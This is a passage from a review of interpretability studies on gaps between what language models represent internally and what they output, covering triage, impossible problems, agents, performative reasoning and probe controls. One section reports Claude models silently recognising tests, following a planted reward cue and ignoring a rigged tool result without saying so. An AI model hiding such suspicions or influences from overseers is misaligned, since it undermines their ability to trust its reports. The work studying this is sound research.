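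Patching and steering are nearly the same method at neighbouring layers, and they gave similar results. At strength 1 they gained as many detections as they lost, as did a random vector. Some of these changes may come from the decoding, because the baseline replies used random sampling and the steered ones used greedy decoding. At strength 5 the steering vector had a net gain of 10 detections and the random vector a net loss of 6, which suggests that the vector's direction matters. The steering vector's best result was a net gain of 15 at strength 10, but the experiment reached its four-hour computing limit before the random vector could be tested at that strength.

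This is the study's only evidence that a direction in the activations affects triage, and steering left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues don't report how steering affected the 256 benign cases, so the vector may simply have lowered the model's threshold for recommending urgent care. They also tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to derive it.

### What the 53 points contain

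The probe at the best layer classified 96.3% of the cases correctly. By the counts above, the model's replies were right on 65 hazards and 216 benign cases, or 70.3%, which is 26 points lower. Comparing accuracies is fairer than subtracting the sensitivity from the AUROC. That difference has no clear meaning, since a model that flagged everything would have a sensitivity of 100%.

The search for key phrases also undercounted the hazards the model detected. It counted "call your doctor" but missed third-person advice, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider. Third-person advice was natural because the prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator. With a better list of phrases, Basu and colleagues found that the model had detected 105 of the 144 hazards (72.9%) in the same replies, which reduced their own estimate of the gap from 53 to 25 percentage points.

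The faulty list could still bias the steering results. They argue that it can't, because it applied equally to steered and unsteered replies, but in at least 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards the model had recommended urgent action in words the list did not cover. Some of the 19 corrections may therefore be changes of phrasing. The steering vector, computed as the difference between "detected" and "missed" hazards, may also be partly a direction for addressing the patient as "you".

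Another problem with the probe's score is that the hazards and the benign cases come mostly from different sources. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Of the 144 hazards, 132 (91.7%) are physician-written, while 188 of the 256 benign cases (73.4%) are real messages. The paper's counts imply that a classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign would have an AUROC of (0.917 + 0.734)/2 = 0.83. It would also be right on 320 of the 400 cases, more than the model's replies were by the original count. Basu and colleagues break down the model's replies by source, but not the probe's results.

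The same counts also show that the source can't be the whole explanation. The 144 hazards and 256 benign cases form 36,864 pairs. If the AUROC of 0.982 describes a single ranking of all the cases, about 680 of these pairs are in the wrong order. The physician wrote both cases in 8,976 pairs. Even if every error fell among these, the probe would order 92% of them correctly, so it must be detecting a difference between hazards and benign cases by the same writer.

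The probe may be detecting mostly vocabulary. An average of the word vectors in a message about a swollen throat is enough to suggest an emergency. The probe's AUROC is already 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little more than look up its vectors for the words. It never falls below 0.954 at any layer, and by layer 23 it has risen only 0.018, to 0.982. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, by contrast, probes did poorly on early layers, as one would expect if the model had to work out the label. A classifier trained on the text alone would show how much of the 0.982 requires a language model, but the paper doesn't include one.

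Even with the better list of phrases, the model missed 39 hazards, which is a serious failure in a triage assistant. The evidence that it had recognised those hazards internally is much weaker than an AUROC of 0.982 suggests.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found a similar gap between detection and action without access to activations. In an earlier test, the consumer service ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of clear emergencies, with false alarms on about 10% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and several other models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. The stated probabilities separated emergencies from other cases with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an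 unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

A high AUROC can therefore accompany a sensitivity near one half even when no information is hidden, since anyone could have obtained the ranking by asking the model for it. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to an unstated preference against referring patients. They can't attribute all of it to this preference, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate, and no one outside the company knows how the service prompted the model. It is unclear whether this explanation fits the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Basu and colleagues tested, because they never asked it for a probability.

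### Impossible mathematics and code

Impossible requests allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can write two nearly identical prompts, only one of which has an answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, built 800 such pairs in mathematics and 800 in Python. The impossible prompts ask for, say, 84 ÷ 0, the square root of −9 in the real numbers, or the value of a line of code that raises an error. The answerable prompt in each pair uses the same operation. Prompt length predicts which prompts are impossible no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

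Models often answer impossible requests as if they were ordinary ones. For example, a model asked for cot(−540°), which is undefined, may reply that it is 0. Du and Hu labelled the replies of four models to about 50 impossible prompts in each subject. Of the 386 replies with a usable label, 202 (52%) were ordinary answers. In the rest, the models said that the value was undefined, that the code would raise an error, or something similar. No model explicitly refused with a phrase such as "I cannot answer".

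Du and Hu looked for a "recognition direction" that separates impossible prompts from answerable ones before the model writes anything. They first removed the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary most, since these mainly reflect topic and wording. They then averaged what remained for each type of prompt and subtracted the answerable average from the impossible one. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction computed this way separated held-out prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.939. The lowest score for any model and subject was 0.841.

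Scores vary widely around the mean by type of problem. Across eight models, the direction scored 0.97 or higher on division by zero and 1.000 on divergent series. It scored between 0.55 and 0.96 on matrices without an inverse, and between 0.67 and 0.87 on undefined trigonometric values such as cot(−540°). Division by zero is visible in the prompt, whereas finding that a matrix has no inverse takes a calculation, so some of the high scores may again reflect the text more than any conclusion the model has reached. Du and Hu rule out length as an explanation, and they find that the direction is much worse at telling hard questions from easy ones (0.61) than at detecting impossibility (0.96), but they don't report a classifier trained on the words or characters of the prompts.

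Du and Hu don't report how well the direction detects the impossible prompts that a model went on to answer, but their figures give a lower bound. If the other models also answer about half of the impossible prompts, and all of the direction's errors fall on that half, the mean AUROC there would still be about 0.88. So for most of these prompts, the signal is present but the reply doesn't reflect it.

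Du and Hu think the signal fails to reach the part of the model that produces refusals. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had found that chat models refuse harmful requests through a single direction in activation space, which can be estimated by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Du and Hu compared this refusal direction with the recognition direction using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine averaged 0.087 and never exceeded 0.130. In the models they checked, the two directions were already close to perpendicular before instruction tuning. When both directions are taken in the full activation space, which includes topic and wording, the average is higher, at 0.240, and one model reaches 0.781.

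The low cosine between the recognition direction and the harmful-content refusal direction explains less than it seems to, because a model can handle an impossible prompt properly without refusing. A good reply to 84 ÷ 0 is "undefined", which isn't a refusal and need not involve the refusal direction. The models gave such replies to about half of the prompts. A more relevant comparison is with a direction that separates the impossible prompts a model handled properly from those it answered anyway. Its cosine with the recognition direction averaged 0.40 in the six best-checked combinations of model and subject. This partial overlap means that the impossibility signal tended to be somewhat weaker for the prompts a model answered than for those it handled properly. Weak recognition is therefore probably part of the explanation, alongside the failure to act on it.

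### Steering along the recognition direction

Du and Hu's strongest evidence comes from an intervention on four models. They added the recognition direction to answerable prompts to see whether the model would start treating them as impossible. They subtracted it from impossible prompts that the model had handled properly to see whether it would start answering them. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which behaviour flipped, minus the percentage that flipped with a random direction of the same size, at the best strength for each entry.

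| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Every entry is positive, but choosing the best strength afterwards inflates all of them, and the "subtracted" columns use only 15 to 29 prompts per model. For Mistral 7B on code, the share of answerable prompts that flipped rose with the strength of the added vector, from 2.1% at the two lowest settings to 12.5% and then 35.4%. The low entries for mathematics occurred because strong steering made the other models produce repetitive nonsense before it changed their verdicts, and Du and Hu counted such text as a failure to flip. They used a language model to help label the replies, and the first author checked only the uncertain ones.

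This signal can change behaviour in both directions, which is more than the triage study established. But both tests turn good replies into bad ones, because adding the direction makes a model call a valid question impossible and subtracting it makes the model invent an answer. The useful intervention would be to add the direction to impossible prompts that the model gets wrong. Du and Hu have some evidence on this from a broader but cruder test of 16 models, with replies scored by pattern matching. At the best strength, the share of impossible prompts that models answered fell by an average of 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in code. These figures don't subtract the effect of adding a random direction.

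Correction may also make a model refuse questions it can answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Du and Hu keep only as a record, the correction strength that produced the most refusals of impossible mathematics in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also made it refuse every answerable question.

The effect hardly extends to questions whose answer is missing from a given passage. The models almost never declined such questions before any intervention, so subtracting the direction could do little to reduce refusals. Adding the direction had effects of 4 to 24 points. Du and Hu therefore limit their claims to requests that break a formal rule.

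### Physical danger and missing information

Some instructions, such as to microwave an egg, are harmless as text but dangerous for a robot to carry out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, trained linear probes on Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to detect unsafe household instructions. On 600 instructions, half of them unsafe, the probes were 86 to 88% accurate and wrongly flagged 12 to 14% of the safe ones.

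When asked whether an instruction was safe, the models caught 85 to 96% of the physical dangers, so they did not ignore these hazards. But they also flagged 25 to 39% of safe instructions, which is the opposite of the error in the triage study. When Wang and colleagues set the 3-billion-parameter model's probe to the same false-alarm rate as the model's own verdicts, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. A classifier based on word counts reached 79.8%, so here too the vocabulary of an instruction was often enough to predict the answer.

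To remove that shortcut, they generated 10,000 instructions to put some object in some place, in which only the combination is dangerous. Each object and each place appears about equally often in safe and unsafe instructions. Word counts then did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.497, while a probe on the 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.905. But a probe trained on arbitrary labels for the same combinations also reached 0.735, by memorising them. When Wang and colleagues tested only on combinations absent from the training data, the real probe scored 0.718 and the arbitrary one 0.398. (Scores below 0.5 are expected in this design, because holding out a safe combination makes its object look slightly more dangerous in the data that remain.)

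This is the best control for wording in any of these studies, and it cuts the probe's score from near-perfect to moderate. The remaining signal is real information about how objects and places interact. On a fixed set of 2,000 of these instructions, the probe averaged 67% accuracy across the safe and unsafe classes, compared with 54 to 58% for the verdicts of models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models again flagged far too many instructions, including at least 71% of the safe ones. As in *Inside-Out*, only the probe was trained on the task. Wang and colleagues also never changed an activation or had a model plan and carry out a task, so their results show only that the danger is decodable.

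*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that write out their reasoning before answering, using mathematics problems that lack necessary information. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved, but did so for between 17% and 54% of these problems. Linear probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end.

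These probes read activations from the model's reasoning, and some of that reasoning already states the conclusion. In one example, the model writes that the problem may lack sufficient information, then keeps trying to solve it until it runs out of space. A probe on those tokens may detect little more than the sentence the model has just written. When the researchers interrupted runs that had got stuck this way and asked for an answer, the models gave a correct "I don't know" at some point in more than half of them.

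The researchers also used the probe to monitor the reasoning and, when necessary, trigger an intervention that encourages abstention. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised abstention on unanswerable problems from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about one point. The probe is therefore useful as a trigger, but this doesn't show that the model's own decision to answer or abstain depends on the activations the probe reads.

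## Do agents and reasoning models act against what they represent?

An agent is a language model that chooses one action after another in some environment. It may misjudge its situation, prefer a bad outcome, or choose the wrong action despite judging the situation correctly and preferring a good outcome. Only the last failure is an encoding-output gap. To tell the three apart, researchers must estimate what the agent believes and prefers, and they must know the best action, so the most detailed study uses a very simple world.

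### A grid with a key and a door

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on navigating a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. The model must collect a key to get through a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. At each step, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the model holds the key. The model writes out its reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down. The study covers 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, the researchers also made the model choose a move at each step without any reasoning.

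Okcu and colleagues trained separate probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. The probes read the last three tokens of either the prompt (before reasoning) or the reasoning (after it). The researchers combined the probes' predictions into a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the grid, and treated this distribution as the agent's belief.

They inferred the agent's preferences from its moves, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Each state's value is a weighted sum of the entries in the model's average activation for that state. The predicted probability of a move is proportional to *e* raised to the value of the state it leads to. They chose the weights that made the agent's actual moves most probable, fitting separate weights for moves made before and after reasoning.

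### Two parts of regret

Write *g*(*s*, *a*) for the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*. If the state is known, the regret of an action is the value of the best available move minus the value of the chosen one. Averaging this over the agent's belief gives the expected regret Δ, which has two parts:

Δ = *R* + *I*

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)]

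*I* = E[max over *a*′ of *g*(*s*, *a*′)] − max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*s*, *a*′)]

Here *a* is the move the agent made, and E is the average over states, weighted by the belief. *R* is the belief-action gap, the value lost by not choosing the move that looks best under the belief. *I* is the value of perfect information, the expected gain from learning the true state before choosing.

Suppose there are only two states and two moves, and the agent's belief gives state 1 a probability of 80%.

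| Move | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| UP | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Best move in each state | 4 | 5 | 4.2 |

If the agent moves UP, *R* is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4, *I* is 4.2 − 3.2 = 1.0, and Δ is 2.4. If it moves LEFT, *R* is 0 and the only loss comes from not knowing the state. *R* measures whether a move fits the agent's belief, so UP still has an *R* of 1.4 even if the true state is 2, where UP is the better move.

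### Reasoning narrows the measured gap

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced *R* by over 40%, but the decoded belief became less precise. On states absent from the probes' training data, the position probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Accuracy for the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs about the environment without making the beliefs themselves more precise.

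The gap is modest. When the state is certain, a regret of 0.467 means that the value model assigns the best move 1.6 times the probability of the chosen one (*e* to the power 0.467). A regret of 0.268 corresponds to a factor of 1.3.

The value model is also the weakest part of the study. On states held out from fitting, it predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, when random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The moves made before reasoning were unevenly distributed, so always guessing the most common one would beat 25% and might beat the value model. If the fitted values are not the agent's preferences, a high *R* may only reflect a poor fit, and the fall in *R* may partly reflect the better fit after reasoning.

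A less certain belief can produce the same pattern of results. If the probability of state 1 in the example above drops from 80% to 60% and nothing else changes, LEFT is worth 2.4 and UP 2.6, so *R* for moving UP falls from 1.4 to 0, *I* rises from 1.0 to 1.8, and Δ falls from 2.4 to 1.8. Each value changes in the same direction as in the study, although the agent's preferences and move stay the same.

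The blur may arise because the probes read the last few reasoning tokens. The grid stays in the prompt, so the model can still look up its position even if those tokens no longer encode it. An earlier study of the same model in similar grids, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that activations contained less information about the layout and more about the next move after reasoning than before it.

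Okcu and colleagues also argue that the activations contain better guidance than the agent follows. In a separate four-room grid, they fitted the value model to the moves of an optimal planner, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. This shows that good moves can be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model had ranked them. A planner's moves are more regular than an agent's randomly sampled ones, and if activations distinguish the cells of a grid, a regression can learn from the planner which cells are closer to the goal.

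More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the agent tried to walk into a wall, although the model correctly answered that this direction was blocked when the researchers asked it separately. Three cases can't show how common such failures are, and the question may have prompted the model to check something it had not checked when it moved. But the same model reached the goal in all 100 runs in Arghal and colleagues' own key-and-door grid, and 98.7% of its moves there were optimal.

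### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues tracked how 1,276 decisions formed by interrupting the reasoning at up to 80 points and making the model choose a move. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text also contained an identifiable commitment to the final move, the forced choice almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

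The researchers asked the model about the four adjacent cells, the key and the door at successive points in its reasoning. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its six answers became right or wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. However, these facts don't determine the shortest route, so a model can answer all six questions correctly and still not identify the best move.

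To test what could change the choice, the researchers gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally chosen for the prompt. Adding one sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct also usually changed the choice. It did so in 62.5% of cases even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95.

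Changing activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole activation at these tokens with one from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the most effective layer.

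Comparing the effects of text and activation edits is unfair here because a transplanted piece of reasoning changes the activations at all its tokens and in every layer, whereas the edits changed a few tokens and left the earlier reasoning available to later layers. Okcu and colleagues also chose the editing site because a probe there could predict how decided the model was, which is different from which move it favoured. They accept that the edits don't show that the information is unused.

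### Correct reasoning, wrong action

Sometimes the contradiction is visible in the text. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. They told the model to calculate a score for each option using the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, then choose the option with the highest score. UCB adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far. The bonus is larger for options the agent has tried less often, which helps keep the agent from settling too early on one that merely started well.

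Schmied and colleagues report that the model's calculations identified the right option 87% of the time. When they did, the model chose that option only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases it made the greedy choice, the best-scoring option among those it had already tried (their introduction gives 64%). They call this the knowing-doing gap. Detecting the gap doesn't require a probe, because the model writes down the correct answer and then acts differently.

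The agent seems to fail mostly because it tries too few options. When the 27-billion-parameter model had to try every option once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the UCB algorithm. The researchers also trained smaller versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the results of their actions. After this training, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the options but still explored too little.

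The size of the gap depends on the model. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three options on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, so for a model this small, most of the problem is in the reasoning. When its reasoning was correct, it chose the right option 41.6% of the time, not far above the one in three expected from guessing. Training the model as a paper-reading agent raised these rates to 16.5% and 50.3%.

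In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the same failure in current systems. They tested the reasoning model GPT-6.1 and 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning. For each of 19,663 situations, from household tasks to customer service, they asked the systems for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded. When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they answered every factual question about the situation correctly 73 to 85% of the time.

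These percentages are high partly because the systems usually get the facts right. GPT-6.1 read 94.3% of situations correctly, so if misreading had nothing to do with errors, 94.3% of its errors would have followed a correct reading. The actual share was 85.2%. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of the situations it read correctly and 29.9% of those it misread, so misreading does make errors more likely. In the three simulated environments, 34%, 64% and 96% of its apparent errors after a correct reading were optimal moves that the answer key had left out.

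Li and colleagues also give a condition for attributing a failure to the decision. At least one action must be right in all the situations that share the same correct answers to the factual questions. Otherwise, a system can know all those answers and still have no way to choose the right action. The six questions in the grid study don't meet this condition.

Li and colleagues wrote 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determine the right action. JEV, one of the fast systems, answered questions about the facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given only the facts, but 79.1% of the time when given the full record of events. Adding its own earlier answers to the record raised this to 96.8%. JEV could therefore extract each fact and apply the rules, but often failed to do both at once. With reasoning, GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 92.8% of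 cases, and it had misread at least one fact in 60 of its 86 errors.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

A reasoning model can also settle on an answer long before its text gives any sign of one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems.

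The study tried three ways of predicting the model's final answer at each point in its reasoning. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most, read the activations up to that point. A forced-answer prompt made the model choose immediately, and another language model, the monitor, read only the text. On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. A linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85%, so the answer is not available at every token.

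On these easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. In one example, the probe assigned the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They measure it by the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the accuracy of all methods started low and improved together. For GPT-OSS, the two benchmarks contrasted less, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

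The monitor's instructions were to give no prediction unless the text showed a clear preference. This inflates the early gap, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of questions, because the same instructions applied to the hard ones. Boppana and colleagues also trained a control probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. Any probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions, so this control can't rule out that the real probe works out part of the answer itself. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from the model.

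Nothing prevents the early answer from reaching the output, since the model gives it as soon as someone asks. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident, and taking the probe's answer, saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. Much of the text after that point therefore contributed little, while the information it left unstated became the answer. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, says in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that "performative" does not imply deception. Training rewards correct answers, so the reasoning has to help the model reach them but doesn't have to disclose when the model has reached one.

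### Unstated suspicions of being tested

Some information in a model's activations never appears in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in Anthropic's Claude models by translating activations into words, a method they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation *h* into a short description, and the other turns the description back into an activation *h*′. Training minimises the average squared distance between *h* and *h*′, so a description has to preserve what distinguishes one activation from another. The trained autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

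Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. It took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said that it suspected a test. The share of aware responses was 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive actions in code, compared with under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

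Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, but they changed in the expected direction when the researchers changed the conditions. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the figures in all six evaluations tested, and steering it away lowered them. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the figures or left them unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

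The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention phrases that were never in the text, and the training doesn't directly reward accuracy. A full language model writes the descriptions, and it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, as an unrestricted probe can. The method also misses some suspicions. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, it detected awareness of being tested less often than Claude stated it outright. The count also includes descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which may reflect a familiar type of problem more than a belief about being watched.

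### Unsaid information can still be used

Information a model doesn't state may still affect its output, and only an intervention can show whether it does. The awareness counts don't show this, since Claude might have responded the same way without any suspicion.

Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tests whether a model uses the information it represents. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd number, so the reward caused the even answers.

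The researchers then took the autoencoder's descriptions at one token of the reward line and replaced "reward" with "penalty". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, which suggests that the model was using the information described. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and it did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

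Information can also influence an answer without determining it. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum before calling the tool. According to a separate analysis, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, both numbers influenced the model's answer, but its own result had more influence than the tool's.

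## How much of the gap comes from the way it is measured?

An encoding-output gap is the difference between a probe's score and the score of the model's output. A flaw in either measurement can create a gap even when the activations contain nothing that the output lacks. For example, the probe may have learned the task from its training labels, the two scores may not be comparable, or the labels may track something other than the truth.

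### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

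| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network can learn almost any tagging. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

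Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too different from the real one. In the real task, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. Selectivity therefore measures a probe's capacity to memorise words, not how much of its real score came from memorising. A linear probe that gets 71% on random tags may have used very little of that capacity on the real ones.

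A control is also uninformative if any probe would fail it on new questions, as with the random labels in *Reasoning Theater*. A useful control has to preserve the shortcut that researchers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average lead in AUROC of 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B.

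### Two scores on different scales

The triage study subtracted a sensitivity from an AUROC. Subtracting one metric from another in this way can produce a large gap even when both are computed from the same score, and so from the same information. Suppose a score is normally distributed with the same spread in each of two equally common groups, and has an AUROC of 0.90. With the best threshold, it classifies 82% of cases correctly. With a threshold 1.5 standard deviations higher, it identifies only 28% of the positive cases and classifies 63% of all cases correctly. Subtracting those two figures from the AUROC gives gaps of 62 and 27 points.

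AUROC and accuracy differ even when the threshold is good. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the probe with an AUROC of 0.964 classified 89.8% of the same items correctly. Using one metric for both the probe and the model avoids this mismatch. The metric can be AUROC, computed from the probe's scores and the model's logit margin, or accuracy, with both thresholds fitted on the same training data. If the model's own threshold is bad, the resulting gap reflects that threshold rather than an advantage of the probe.

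The choice of layer adds a smaller bias. Researchers usually train a probe on every layer and report the best one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four classifiers that use only the prompt. Kazei notes that the probe would score slightly higher even if the activations contained no signal, and after a test with shuffled labels, he does not count leads of about one percentage point as evidence. Villuri and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the layer using only the training data.

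### Wrong answers that look wrong

Many claims about hidden knowledge come from experiments in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on their logic problems. The models wrote their own conclusions, and two other language models graded them, agreeing in 99 to 100% of cases. The probes appeared to predict correctness well. The researchers then trained a classifier on ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, and tested both the probes and the classifier on new problems.

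| How answers were graded | Ten visible features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict (4-billion-parameter model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient (4-billion-parameter model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

These models usually fail by writing fragments and incomplete conclusions, so a wrong answer can be recognized from its text. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new problems better than any probe did.

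A probe can predict less accurately than ten visible features even when the activations contain at least as much information, because a probe with thousands of weights may generalize less well to new problems. Adding the hidden states to the visible features also did not improve the prediction, which is stronger evidence against hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this design can't establish hidden knowledge, not that there is none.

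The grading method can also create a false signal. If a program marks an answer as correct when it contains three words from the reference answer, long answers will pass more often, so any activation that reflects length will predict the grade. Testing the probe on new topics won't expose the problem, because long answers will pass more often there too. In the experiment, replacing keyword grades with the judges' verdicts reduced the share of answers counted as strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked. A probe trained on the keyword grades would largely have learned to predict how the program grades.

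### Questions that look hard

Whether a model will answer correctly can be partly predicted from the question alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer questions correctly. The encoder had no access to Llama's activations and is too small to store many of the facts, but it can still recognise a question's topic and type. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the topic alone predicts many of its errors. Incomplete answer keys add to the effect. One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field and marks other correct answers as wrong, so questions about people's fields will seem harder than they are.

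Seo and colleagues then removed some of these shortcuts by testing on topics absent from the training data and, for two datasets, leaving out questions with only two possible answers. They also tried a simple output-based score, the model's confidence in its first token when told to answer in one word. The table gives AUROCs.

| Dataset | Question text only | Probe | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
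| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no two-way questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
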